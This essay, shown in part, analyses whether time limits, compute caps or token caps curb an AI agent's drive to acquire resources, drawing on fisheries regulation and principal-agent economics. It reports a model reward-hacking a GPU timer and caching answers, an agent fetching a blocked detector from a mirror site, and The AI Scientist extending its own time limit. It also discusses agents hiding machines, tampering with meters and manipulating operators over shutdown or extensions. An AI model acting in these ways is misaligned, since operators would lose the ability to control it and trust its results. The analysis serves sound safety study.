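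A deadline weakens the incentive only if the agent doesn't care what happens afterward. An agent that wants the small language model to be as good as possible, rather than to score well when the ten hours are up, could start a training run on an outside machine and let it continue after its own work has stopped. A deadline may even make outside machines more attractive to this agent, because the agent is about to lose the machine it has.

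BoMAI avoids the problem because its designers specify exactly what it maximizes. Developers of today's agents can't do that. Thorstad points out that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for in training. Rewarding an agent only for what it achieves by the deadline may well teach it to care only about that, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Very short deadlines, or no network

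Someone who favors time limits can reply that ten hours is too long. If renting takes six minutes of the agent's full attention and 90% of the work can run in parallel, one extra machine isn't worth renting when the deadline is shorter than about 13 minutes. Fifteen extra machines aren't worth renting when it is shorter than about seven minutes. Such short deadlines would discourage renting, but few open-ended jobs can be done in seven minutes, and even an hour was far too short for the training job.

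Splitting a long job into many short runs allows some of the work that a time limit would otherwise prevent, but it can also let the agent spread setup across runs. If the agent opens an account in one run and leaves the password in a file, it can start using machines at once in the next. To prevent this, somebody would have to erase everything between runs except the work itself, and check that the work contains no passwords. The agent would also have to be indifferent to how later runs turn out, as BoMAI is.

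The other reply is to cut off the network, which puts almost all outside machines out of reach. The drawback is that the agent can no longer look things up or download data that nobody thought to provide. Cutting off the network also works just as well with a compute cap, because ten hours and ten machine-hours are the same limit on one machine, but a token cap would still need a separate time limit.

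## The view that a cap on compute or tokens leaves the weakest drive

A ten-hour deadline gives an agent a good reason to rent a second machine. Under a cap of ten machine-hours, a second machine doesn't help if its hours count toward the cap, because it only uses up the allowance faster.

This argument doesn't depend on how long setup takes, so faster agents don't weaken it the way they weaken the case for time limits. Looking for a machine whose use counts toward the cap even sets the agent back slightly, because it could have used that computation on its task.

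The argument also works for long jobs. The agent that can add 5% to its number of machines with an hour's work expanded to about fifty machines under a hundred-hour deadline. Under a cap of a hundred machine-hours, it would never expand, because each machine-hour spent on expansion would leave one less for the task and the new machines would not raise the cap. A compute cap can be as large as the job needs and still discourage this kind of growth, while a time limit discourages it only if the limit is short.

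An agent can still gain from acquiring a machine whose use counts toward the cap if that machine is better than its own. Under a cap on machine-hours, moving a job to a processor that is twice as fast lets the agent do 20 units of work instead of 10. Capping arithmetic operations instead, or counting each hour on a faster machine as more than one hour, mostly removes this incentive. Extra machines also help if the job needs more memory than one machine has, or if someone rewards the agent for finishing early.

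### Bounded tasks and bounded resources

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for building AI systems around limits of this general kind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes that people could get what they want from very advanced AI through many separate services, without building a single agent that pursues broad goals of its own. According to LessWrong's *AI Services*, a service in Drexler's sense delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

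Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would give an agent reason to acquire resources, but he thinks all of them are indefinite in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent translator needn't have one either. He argues that for such a task, pursuing resources for the longer term "would offer no net benefit" and would waste the resources the system has.

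He also argues that harder optimization can make a system safer if its designers penalize it for the resources it uses. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, because anything that let it do so would slow it down. In the same way, abilities that don't help with an AI system's task use up resources, so optimization tends to remove them. Drexler writes that the components of a well-optimized system will have no spare time to think about world domination. The penalty doesn't have to match the market price of computation, and designers can set it at whatever level shapes the system best.

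Drexler only partly supports a compute cap, because he limits time and resources together and doesn't argue for one over the other. One of his bounded tasks, which is very close to the ten-hour training job, is to design an AI system for some purpose "using given machine resources within an acceptably short time". He thinks this requires no open-ended activity in the world, which is true if the agent keeps to the machines it has. But the training job has no natural endpoint, so the agent could always do better with more machines, and Drexler's argument includes no reason for it to leave other machines alone.

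His own example of a dangerous system is one with internet access, trained to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts, that might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. A fixed number of machine-hours would limit how much that system could compute, but its goal would be just as open-ended.

An agent that is charged for computation stops when another machine-hour would add less to its score than the charge, while an agent under a cap keeps going until it has used its allowance. An uncounted machine still has value to the agent in both cases. If the charge equals the shadow price of the cap, the agent does the same amount of work under both, and its first uncounted hour is worth the same too.

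Arbital, where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the entries on AI alignment, describes the more ambitious approach of changing the agent's goal. Designers would penalize the agent for its impact on the world and give it goals that it could meet with limited effort in a limited region of space and time. Such an agent would probably acquire only the minimum resources its task required. Designers would have to build both features deliberately, and if they failed, the agent would by default seek more resources. A compute cap is much easier to build because it leaves the goal unchanged, but for the same reason, an agent that finds a way around the cap has an incentive to use it.

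### Letting the provider count the tokens

A token cap is easier to enforce than a compute cap, because the agent's language model normally runs on its provider's computers. The provider already counts the tokens used at every step for billing, and the agent can't reach the counter. When the allowance runs out, the provider can refuse the next request. The agent then can't make further decisions with that model, no matter how many machines it has found. Subagents that use the same account draw on the same allowance.

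Tokens also measure something that acquiring resources requires, namely the model's own thinking. Suppose an agent has a million tokens, about as many as the agent on GPT-5.1 Codex Max used in an average training run, and that getting a second machine to work would take 50,000. The agent has to give up a twentieth of its thinking before it gets anything back. Producing the tokens faster doesn't reduce this cost, whereas it does reduce the time that setup takes out of a ten-hour limit. (A more skillful agent would still pay less, because it would make fewer mistakes along the way.)

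The argument is strong when a task needs only thinking, such as finding a proof, but much weaker for the training job, where processes the agent starts do most of the computing.

### Where tokens and computation come apart

Larger models use more computation per token. As a rule of thumb, a language model does two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A token from a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about ten times as much computation as one from a model with 7 billion. If a token cap counts both tokens equally, an agent that can choose between models has a reason to get access to the biggest one, even when a smaller one would be good enough.

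Rereading text causes a larger discrepancy. Suppose an agent takes 104 turns, like the one on Claude Opus 4.5, and adds a thousand tokens to the text at each turn. The text ends up 104,000 tokens long, but the scaffold sends the model the whole text so far at every turn, so the model reads about 5.5 million tokens in all. Providers usually cache input, storing the results of processing text the model has already read. Reading it again then takes much less computation, though it may still count in full toward a token cap.

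If cached input counts in full, the agent can save tokens by dividing the work among subagents that each start with a short text. Four subagents that take 26 turns each would read about 1.4 million tokens in total, plus the tokens needed to brief them. So even a cap that counts every token can give an agent a reason to run more processes. Counting cached input at a lower rate would weaken that reason.

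The largest discrepancy comes from jobs that an agent starts with its tools, and some of their computation may itself be thinking. An agent with an H100 can download a freely available language model and use it on the H100 to write thousands of training examples. The provider of the agent's main model wouldn't count those tokens, and the agent wouldn't need an outside machine to produce them. A compute cap on the H100 would cover the work. Using both caps therefore makes sense for an agent that thinks on its provider's computers and runs jobs on its own hardware.

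### Short seasons and large fleets

The Pacific halibut fishery has used limits on both time and quantity, and records of it go back about a century. From 1932, the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC) closed the season in each area once the fleet had caught that year's limit. Before the closure, each boat could catch as much as it was able to. The fleet as a whole had a limit on quantity, but each boat was limited by time, so its owner had good reason to want a bigger boat or a second one.

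According to the fisheries scientist Bernard Skud, the fleet grew from 497 licensed vessels in 1975 to 1,462 in 1981, while the season in the main Gulf of Alaska area shrank from 128 days to 13. Another two to four thousand boats were too small to need a license. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing one another in a season of two or three days (Kotlarov 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*).

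Entering the race was easy because almost any vessel would do, including an open skiff or a salmon boat, and the gear was simple to buy and use. Few people would build a boat for a three-day season, but many already had one for other fish. Short seasons failed to keep them out for much the same reason that a ten-hour deadline fails to discourage an agent from renting.

The short seasons didn't cause all of this growth. The growth also shortened the seasons, because a larger fleet reaches the catch limit sooner. In the model fitted to the halibut fishery in *A Model of Regulated Open Access Resource Use* (Homans and Wilen, 1997), regulators set the season according to the fleet's capacity, and boats join until joining is no longer profitable. Kotlarov adds that boats came over from the salmon and crab fisheries when those did badly. The history is better evidence that short seasons don't prevent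 a buildup of boats than that they cause one.

In 1995, US regulators gave eligible vessel owners and leaseholders off Alaska their own shares of the annual catch limit, so a second boat no longer entitled anyone to more fish. Seasons that had lasted only a few days in some cases grew to more than eight months, and by 2014 the number of halibut boats had fallen by 73%, according to Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*. They attribute only part of the decline to the quotas. Catch limits also shrank, which gave people another reason to share boats, and many of the boats that left seem to have moved to other fisheries.

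Evidence from elsewhere makes it more likely that the quotas mattered. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Slowing the race to fish*, describe how racing leads fishermen to invest too much in boats. According to Nature Asia, their study of 39 US fisheries found that catch shares, meaning quotas for individual fishermen, boats or cooperatives, slowed the race and lengthened seasons. The study compared these fisheries with similar ones without catch shares, as Sea Grant explains. Some halibut boats off Washington, Oregon and California still fish in short derbies, according to IPHC's *Commercial Fisheries*.

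Extra capacity is valuable under a time limit, but under a personal limit on quantity it is useless beyond what the owner needs to reach the limit. This much is also true of AI agents, and it is a reason to think a compute cap gives them a weaker drive to acquire resources than a time limit does.

However, a catch quota limits output, while a compute cap limits an input. A fisherman with a quota of 10,000 pounds can't land 11,000 by getting better equipment, but an agent with ten machine-hours can raise its score by getting better data or help from another model. The closest equivalent of a catch quota would be to stop the agent at a certain score, after which it would have no use for more resources of any kind.

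The fishery also had a limit on total quantity long before 1995, but because the boats shared it, the limit didn't stop the race. A single agent with its own compute cap has no rivals for that computation. If several agents share one cap, each can do more of its own task by using the computation before the others do, and more machines would help it do that. The argument therefore works only if each agent has its own cap.

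The personal quotas didn't stop fishermen from wanting a bigger limit either. Those who wanted to catch more could buy quota shares from others. Kotlarov also describes owners who kept their boats fishing at a loss before the program began because they expected to receive shares in proportion to their past catches. A developer who based an agent's next compute cap on how much it used last time would create a similar incentive.

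Finally, fish are easier to count than computation. Halibut boats sell to permitted buyers, who must report every landing, and regulators deduct each one from the quota holder's account. In 2011, 1,052 boats landed 97.5% of the halibut quota, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Catch Shares Report*. A provider can count an agent's tokens much as a fish buyer records landings, but nobody can keep such a count across all the machines that an agent might find on the internet.

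### Tight caps and uncounted machines

The case for a compute cap holds only for machines that count toward it. An uncounted machine is worth more the tighter the cap is, because the agent has less computation of its own. Suppose the agent's score rises by the same amount each time it doubles its work. With a cap of C machine-hours, h uncounted hours are worth

log₂(1 + h/C)

doublings. Ten uncounted hours are worth about a seventh of a doubling to an agent with a hundred machine-hours, one doubling to an agent with ten, and about three and a half to an agent with only one.

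Shortening a deadline doesn't have this effect. If the work splits perfectly and a second machine is ready at once, the machine doubles the agent's work whether the deadline is a hundred hours away or one. If setup takes six minutes, the gain falls slightly as the deadline shortens, from 0.99 of a doubling at ten hours to 0.93 at one hour. So an operator worried that an agent is trying to get outside machines can reduce its reason to do so by shortening its deadline, but may increase that reason by tightening its compute cap.

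The same is true of tokens. An agent about to run out has a strong reason to find another language model, or another account with the same provider, and the provider's count for the first account will still be accurate.

Arbital calls the general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers rule out something an agent would otherwise do, the agent may switch to the most similar plan they didn't rule out. Arbital's example is an AI that values having an off-switch, so it keeps its own but builds other agents without one. An agent with a compute cap might likewise stop renting machines on its operator's account and look for machines the operator doesn't know about.

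A defender of compute caps can reply that machines whose hours go uncounted are harder to get. The easiest way to rent a machine is usually through an account that the operator pays for, and those hours appear on the bill. To get uncounted hours, the agent might have to find a free trial, use someone else's password or persuade a stranger to help, all of which take longer and may fail. A compute cap therefore makes most of the machines the agent can easily get worthless to it, even if it makes the rest more valuable.

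A compute cap may leave an agent with fewer machines worth acquiring, which is an advantage, but it also gives the agent more reason to hide the ones it does acquire. An agent with only a time limit can gain as much from a machine it rents openly as from one it hides, whereas under a compute cap only the hidden machine is useful.

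## The view that what gets counted matters more than the unit

On this view, a budget in any unit works if the meter covers everything useful to the agent, and fails otherwise. An agent with a ten-hour deadline gains from a second machine because the deadline doesn't count that machine's hours separately. A cap on machine-hours would count them, but the agent could still gain from a machine hidden from the meter. Both budgets fail because they leave out something the agent can use, so the choice of unit looks secondary.

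A time limit can become a compute cap without a change of unit. If the operator adds up the running time of every machine and stops the agent when the total reaches ten hours, the budget is still in hours, but a second machine no longer gives the agent more computing time.

Suppose an agent's score depends on several resources, such as machine-hours, tokens and help from other models. The meter charges aᵢ for each unit of resource i, and the agent has to stop when the total charge reaches its budget. If the agent can get as much of each resource as its budget will pay for, its best plan satisfies

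fᵢ = λaᵢ

for every resource it uses. Here fᵢ is how much one more unit of resource i would add to the score, and λ is the shadow price of the budget. One more counted unit adds fᵢ but uses up budget that would have added λaᵢ elsewhere, so the agent gains nothing. If the meter misses the resource, aᵢ is zero and the agent keeps the whole of fᵢ. It makes no difference whether the budget is in hours, tokens or dollars.

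The meter also has to weight resources roughly by how useful they are. If it counts a fast machine the same as a slow one, an agent still gains by switching to the fast one. A complete meter therefore has to include everything useful and give each item a sensible weight, which is difficult.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists know this problem from employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

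Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a contractor remodeling a house to show when the opponents are right. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The pay is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the reward per unit of x and β is a fixed sum. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain amount and finds both kinds of attention equally tiring.

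If α is even slightly above zero, the contractor earns more for every hour moved from detail to speed without doing extra work, and so moves all of them. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, the homeowner has then paid for nothing. If α is zero, the contractor is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even though speed can be measured.

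A commission draws effort toward measured output by making it more rewarding, whereas a cap on one input makes that input scarce and pushes the agent toward inputs that aren't measured. If an uncounted machine-hour is free and just as good as a counted one, the agent has reason to use it as soon as the cap binds.

That extreme result depends on the two inputs being perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when two activities support each other, rewarding one encourages the other too. Similarly, if the agent needs 50,000 counted tokens to direct each hour of work on a machine the budget doesn't count, a cap of five million tokens also limits it to 100 hours on that machine.

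A budget that doesn't constrain the agent corresponds to a fixed wage. An operator who can measure only a few of the useful inputs may therefore do better to cap those inputs loosely than tightly. But operators usually set budgets because computation costs money, so they can't always afford a loose one.

### A timer that watched one stream

Timing can leave out some of the work being measured, as a case from July 2025 shows, even though time passes at the same rate whatever the agent does. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The model practiced on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford, each with a working program. The reward was the original program's running time divided by the new program's.

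A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. Operations in one stream run in order, while operations in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. A program could create a second stream, do the real work there and leave the main stream nearly empty. The GPU then reached the end marker almost immediately, while the work was still running. The timing code waited for the whole GPU to finish only after it had recorded the time.

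Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of the 250 programs, where it produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a plain-language account of the project, calls the speedups "entirely fake". To fix the problem, the team had to change the timer so that the main stream waited for all of a program's other streams before the end marker, because changing the model's instructions wasn't enough.

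The loophole seems to have also affected the published results. An early abstract of *CUDA-L1* gives an average speedup of 17.7 times and a peak of 449. An outside reader complained that the timings on extra streams lacked proper synchronization. After correcting this and other problems, the reader found speedups below 1.5 times in five randomly chosen tasks. The team replied that it had fixed the timing. The average is now 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120. The timing fix probably explains most of the drop, but the reader had also objected to weak baselines and stored results.

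The training also produced tricks that didn't involve streams. Some programs made the task smaller. Others stored an answer and returned it when a new input arrived at the same memory address. A second language model examined programs after a sudden jump in reward and caught just over 60% of the cheating.

This shows that a clock counts only the work done between its start and stop marks, on the part of the machine it monitors. All the streams ran on the same GPU, so no resources came from outside. Training reinforced whatever programs scored well, so this could happen without any intention to cheat.

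A deadline is harder to get around than this timer was. KernelBench let the hidden work finish and then used the result, but an operator who collects an agent's files after ten hours gets nothing from a job still running elsewhere. A deadline loses some of this advantage if the operator's clock can pause.

### Clocks that pause

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, can limit an agent's time in two ways. According to *Setting Limits*, part of the software's documentation, a time limit covers all elapsed time, while a working limit leaves out time spent waiting for a busy model provider, a free slot on shared equipment or a person to approve an action. Leaving out these waits makes sense when comparing models, because a model shouldn't score worse just because its provider was busy.

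However, background processes in the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment where it runs commands, can continue during a wait, and Inspect doesn't count that time toward the limit. Suppose an agent with a working limit of ten minutes starts a training run in the background, then requests an action that a person takes twenty minutes to approve. The agent gains twenty minutes of training without using any of its working time, so it could benefit from slow approvals.

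UK AISI warns that working time can undercount in this way and advises users to always set a time limit as well. Its example combines a ten-minute working-time limit with a thirty-minute time limit, so the run ends within thirty minutes no matter how much of that time isn't counted as working time.

Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for the software company's agent tool, describes caps on money, tokens and working time. A run stops when it reaches any of them. Docker doesn't count the time a session spends idle while its user reads or types, because otherwise the budget could run out while the user takes a break. It measures working time as the sum of the agents' turns. Under a literal reading of that definition, two subagents that work side by side for five minutes use ten minutes of the budget. The "time" budget would then be closer to a compute cap, except that it adds up time across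 agents instead of machines.

Subagents also share one allowance for the run. As Docker points out, if each had its own, an agent could multiply its total allowance just by starting more of them. Sharing removes this incentive to start more subagents, whether the budget is in dollars, tokens or minutes.

But Docker's meter also has gaps. It keeps its counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero, even if the agent then resumes an old conversation. It doesn't enforce the budget on agents that run in a third-party harness. A model with no listed price adds nothing to the spending total, though Docker warns the user. Docker also checks limits only between turns and doesn't interrupt a command that has already started, so an eight-hour training command could finish under a fifteen-minute limit unless something else stopped it.

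These gaps hardly matter to someone who wants to avoid an unexpected bill, but they matter more if the agent can find them and has a strong reason to get more work done.

### Ten hours and five million tokens

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) counted more of the resources its agents used. It gave them between 2.6 and 5.6 million items at a time, such as product listings, and asked for an answer about each. Running the agent's own model on every item would have far exceeded the budget, so the agent had to build something that needed fewer resources, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program. It had one GPU, ten hours and five million tokens, and the run ended when either the time or the tokens ran out.

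The token count is weighted:

cost = new input + (cached input)/10 + 2 × output

Counting cached input at a tenth gives an agent much less reason to start subagents just to reduce rereading. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 104 turns, splitting the work among four subagents saves about 4.1 million tokens of a five-million-token budget if every token counts in full, but about 0.4 million if cached input counts at a tenth.

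The agent could also call its own model from a program, for example to label training data, and those calls counted toward the same five-million-token budget. Sonthalia and colleagues barred it from calling other models through their providers. All internet traffic went through a proxy that recorded requests and blocked sources that would reveal the answers.

The agent reached the token cap in 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of those it hadn't delivered the required output. In the other 39 runs the agent stopped by itself, so the ten-hour limit didn't end any run. Extra tokens would often have been useful in this experiment, while an eleventh hour would probably have helped very little.

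Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limits, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra tokens helped. On a task of telling AI-written documents from human ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. On another task, judging how well products matched search queries, GPT 5.6 Sol's average rose by only 0.074 and stayed at about half of what the model scored when it judged products one at a time. Some of the improvement may have come from agents submitting answers they had failed to submit the first time. Chance also plays a part, since there were two runs for each model and task.

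Even this meter leaves some useful work uncounted. Agents could download freely available models and run them on the GPU without using any of their token allowance. In two runs, an agent on Claude Sonnet 5 put every item through a small ready-made model and did badly. The deadline limited how long such a model could run, but neither budget counted the computation others had already used to train it.

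In one of the 60 runs, the proxy blocked an agent on GLM 5.3 Flash from the main site for downloading models, with a message that included "Do not attempt to circumvent." The agent then got a detector it wasn't supposed to have, trained partly on the dataset used in the test, from a mirror site that the block list had missed. The agent recorded this in its final write-up, and a language model that Sonthalia and colleagues used to audit the runs flagged it. They extended the block list and repeated the run. One case in 60 is weak evidence about how often agents do this, but it shows that an agent can respond to a block by using a source that nobody has blocked.

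### Separate caps or a price on everything

An operator who wants to limit several resources can cap each one separately or count them all against one budget, using set exchange rates. Separate caps need no exchange rates, and each cap still limits its resource even if the operator has badly misjudged how useful the others are. But an agent with a ten-hour limit that uses up its tokens after four hours can't trade the remaining six hours for more tokens.

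With a single budget in dollars, the agent could have bought fewer machine-hours and more tokens from the start. Docker's spending cap is a budget of this kind for models, since it adds up what they cost. Sonthalia and colleagues use relative prices for different kinds of token but keep time separate. If the prices are wrong, the agent uses too much of whatever is underpriced.

An operator could also subtract points for each unit used and set no cap. Suppose the score rises by one point each time the agent doubles its computation, and the operator subtracts 0.05 points for each machine-hour. The agent would use about 29 hours, and hiding one of them would raise its score by 0.05 points. With a hard cap of ten hours instead of the penalty, a hidden hour would add about 0.14 points. The penalty gives the agent less reason to hide hours in this example only because it lets the agent use almost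 three times as much computation. To hold the agent to ten hours, the operator would need to subtract about 0.14 points an hour, and a hidden hour would then be worth about as much as it is under the cap.

A charge does let the operator choose how large the incentive is, because a hidden hour can never be worth more than the amount charged for it. Under a cap, the value of a hidden hour depends on the task, and the operator may not know it.

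A cap has a practical advantage over a charge because ordinary software can enforce it by refusing the next request. A charge affects only an agent that tries to maximize its score minus the charge. A developer can subtract the charge from the score during training, but telling an already trained agent about the charge may have little effect.

### No list of resources is complete

The obvious objection is that nobody can list everything an agent might find useful. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They prove that if an agent responds partly to an evaluation that leaves out some aspects of quality, it puts too little effort into those aspects. They also argue that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because each tool and many pairs of tools can go wrong in their own way.

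With T tools, they assume at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

aspects of quality, where α (unrelated to the contractor's commission) is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair does, ten tools have 55 aspects and forty have 820. An evaluator who adds five checks for each new tool covers 91% of them with ten tools but only 24% with forty. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero unless the effort put into evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

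The second result applies less neatly to budgets. A machine-hour is the same resource whichever tool started the job, so a meter doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of tools. A single record of payments could cover rented machines, paid models and purchased data. It would miss free trials, borrowed passwords and favors from strangers, but the list of omissions needn't grow with the square of the number of tools.

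Each new meter can still leave a new gap. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the stream trick among several exploits and reports that new ones, often harder to detect, appear after the known ones are fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself. For a budget, that would mean tampering with the meter, for example by restarting a server to erase its counts.

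One reply is that an incomplete meter can still be useful. In the model with one machine and a cap of ten machine-hours, cutting the uncounted share of the work from 90% to 50% lowers the maximum work the agent can do from 100 units to 20. How well an incomplete meter works depends on how useful the remaining uncounted resources are and how hard they are to get.

An operator can also check a meter against physical limits, as the Stanford researchers do with reported speeds. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so if a program is timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds, the timer must have missed some of the work. The same processor can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in ten hours. If an agent returned a result that needed more than that, it must have used computation from elsewhere.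 The check is easy for matrix multiplication but much harder for a trained model, since nobody knows the minimum computation needed to produce one.

No list of what to count is complete, which also weakens the claim that the unit is secondary. If a meter missed nothing, hours, machine-hours and tokens would all work. When an agent finds resources the meter missed, a deadline still limits how long it can benefit from them, but a cap on machine-hours or tokens does not. So the unit matters most when coverage is poor. UK AISI's advice to set a clock limit alongside the working limit reflects this.

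### Closing off access

An operator may not need to count a resource if the agent can't reach it. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. They write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and they show that an employer should forbid more outside activities when the employee's main work is harder to measure. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage needs more rules than a salesperson whose commission already gives a good reason to get back to selling.

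Studies of electronics firms fit this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Employers can more easily stop their own staff from selling other companies' products. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their theory can also explain the finding by who owns the customers' goodwill.

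Their model also helps in deciding what to block. The activity to forbid may be more valuable than one the employer allows, but so attractive that the employee would spend too much time on it. For an AI agent, rented machines might be more useful than web pages and still be the better thing to block, because the agent could always use another machine but would soon have enough web pages.

Sonthalia and colleagues took this approach when they barred the agent from calling providers for any model except its own, even one from the same company. They could have weighted and counted each model's tokens instead, but then they would have had to decide how many Sonnet tokens are worth one Opus token.

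Blocking a list of forbidden things has the same weakness as counting, as the mirror site showed. An operator can avoid this by blocking everything except an approved list. The agent could then reach only resources that somebody had considered in advance, and the operator would need to meter only those. An approved site can still give the agent access to unapproved resources, for instance if it lets users run code. The agent would also be unable to use helpful sites that nobody had thought to approve.

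## The view that no budget removes the drive

A complete meter would make outside machines worthless to an agent, but the agent would still have a reason to want a bigger budget. Whatever unit the budget is measured in, an increase is valuable to the agent as long as it could do better with more.

On this view, a budget restricts what an agent can use but doesn't change its goal. An agent told to make a small language model as good as possible still has that goal when it has only ten hours. As long as more work would raise its score, it has a reason to want something outside the limit, and the budget's unit determines what that is. Under a time limit it may be a second machine, under a compute cap a hidden one, and under a complete meter a larger allowance. The agent doesn't need a separate drive to acquire machines, because its goal already gives it a reason to, so there is no such drive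 for a budget to remove.

A goal that the agent can fully meet removes the incentive, but fewer goals qualify than one might expect. By Arbital's test, the incentive remains if every plan could be slightly improved by using one more joule of energy. Even an agent whose only goal is to keep one button pressed could use the energy of another star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

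A target score can give an open-ended job an endpoint, but only if the agent can reach it within its budget. If the target is 20% and the agent is at 19% when time is nearly up, a second machine could make the difference between the full reward and none.

### Getting the limit raised

In the model with one machine and ten hours, another ten hours doubles the agent's output to 20 units, even if none of the work can run in parallel. Slow setup and sequential work make a time limit look good because they reduce the value of outside machines, but they don't reduce the value of more time, since an extension needs no setup and the agent doesn't have to split the work. Doubling a compute cap also doubles the agent's output, even if the cap counts every machine.

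A higher limit doesn't always help much, though. Many of the weak results that Sonthalia and colleagues found were unrelated to running out of tokens.

A theorem about switching agents off makes the general point more precise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the result, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved for an agent that someone can turn off by pressing a button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about interfering with the button only for the consequences. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed.

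Running out of budget also stops the agent, so the theorem applies to an agent that can influence when it stops and would score higher by continuing. The proof holds whether the budget is measured in hours, machine-hours or tokens.

The easiest assumption to reject is that the agent doesn't mind interfering. Thorstad describes his dog dropping something disgusting when asked. The dog would generally rather eat the thing, but apparently not once it has been told to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once its budget is gone.

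That still leaves open what the agent does beforehand. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which describes a test of whether agents comply with shutdown requests, acknowledges this gap. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. Similarly, an agent with a time limit could talk its operator into doubling the limit and then stop exactly on time.

### The soft budget constraint

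The Hungarian economist János Kornai called an organization's budget constraint soft when it can expect someone else to cover its overspending. If a government always pays a factory's losses, the factory's managers have little reason to economize and can behave almost as if they had no budget. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) lists subsidies, tax relief and cheap loans among the ways to soften a budget. Kornai argues that softening makes firms respond less to prices, wastes resources and can create excess demand. He studied Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the first socialist economies to try some decentralization, but he also saw signs of soft budgets in mixed economies.

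An agent that expects an extension has similar reasons to plan beyond its budget. Suppose it can choose between an eight-hour plan worth 12 points and a fifteen-hour plan worth 20, and an unfinished plan is worth nothing. With a firm ten-hour limit, it should choose the shorter plan. If it thinks there is an 80% chance of getting five more hours, it should choose the longer plan, which is then worth 16 points on average. The longer plan is better whenever the chance of an extension is above 60%.

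The operator then finds it hard to refuse more time. After ten hours, the operator must either pay for five more, about $15 at the rental prices in *PostTrainBench*, or throw away everything the agent has done. Granting the extension is sensible each time, but an agent that has learned to expect extensions no longer has a ten-hour limit. The operator can avoid this by asking for usable work at regular intervals, so that stopping on time loses less.

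Some researchers want agents' budgets to be soft. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes that an agent close to exhausting its budget should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more resources, because stopping it abruptly may destroy useful knowledge and half-finished plans. This is a fair point, and an agent that can ask openly may have less reason to look for machines in secret. But such an agent also gains from overstating its case, for instance by exaggerating how close it is to a breakthrough.

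A budget also constrains an agent less if it resets after every restart, unless a total limits all the attempts together. *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes a system that writes and runs its own experiments, limits each round of debugging to one dollar of language-model use and 90 minutes of running time. It also sets totals of ten dollars and six hours, so four rounds of 90 minutes use up all the time.

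### Who holds the counter

How easily an agent can get a larger budget depends on who controls the limit and what raising it requires. A deadline is easy to extend if the operator controls it, because the operator only has to wait longer and keep paying for the machine. The operator can't move some dates, such as the closing date of a competition. A token cap is also easy to raise if the model's provider will sell more tokens, though someone with authority over the account has to approve the purchase. A compute cap can be harder to raise on a shared cluster, which may have no free processors, but on rented machines it mostly takes money.

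Tampering is a separate risk, and it is greatest when the agent controls the machine that holds the timer or the record of machine-hours.

An operator can also let the agent control part of the limit. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out studies with human participants. The coding agent chooses how long its own programs may run, up to a fixed maximum. Below that maximum, it doesn't need to persuade anyone or tamper with anything to get more time.

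### The AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, an AI system tried to extend its own time limit in experiments by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, who had built it to do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. According to their technical report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), it did this when some of its experiments exceeded the limit, instead of trying to make its code faster. The developers had done little to isolate the code it ran, and they recommended strict isolation in future.

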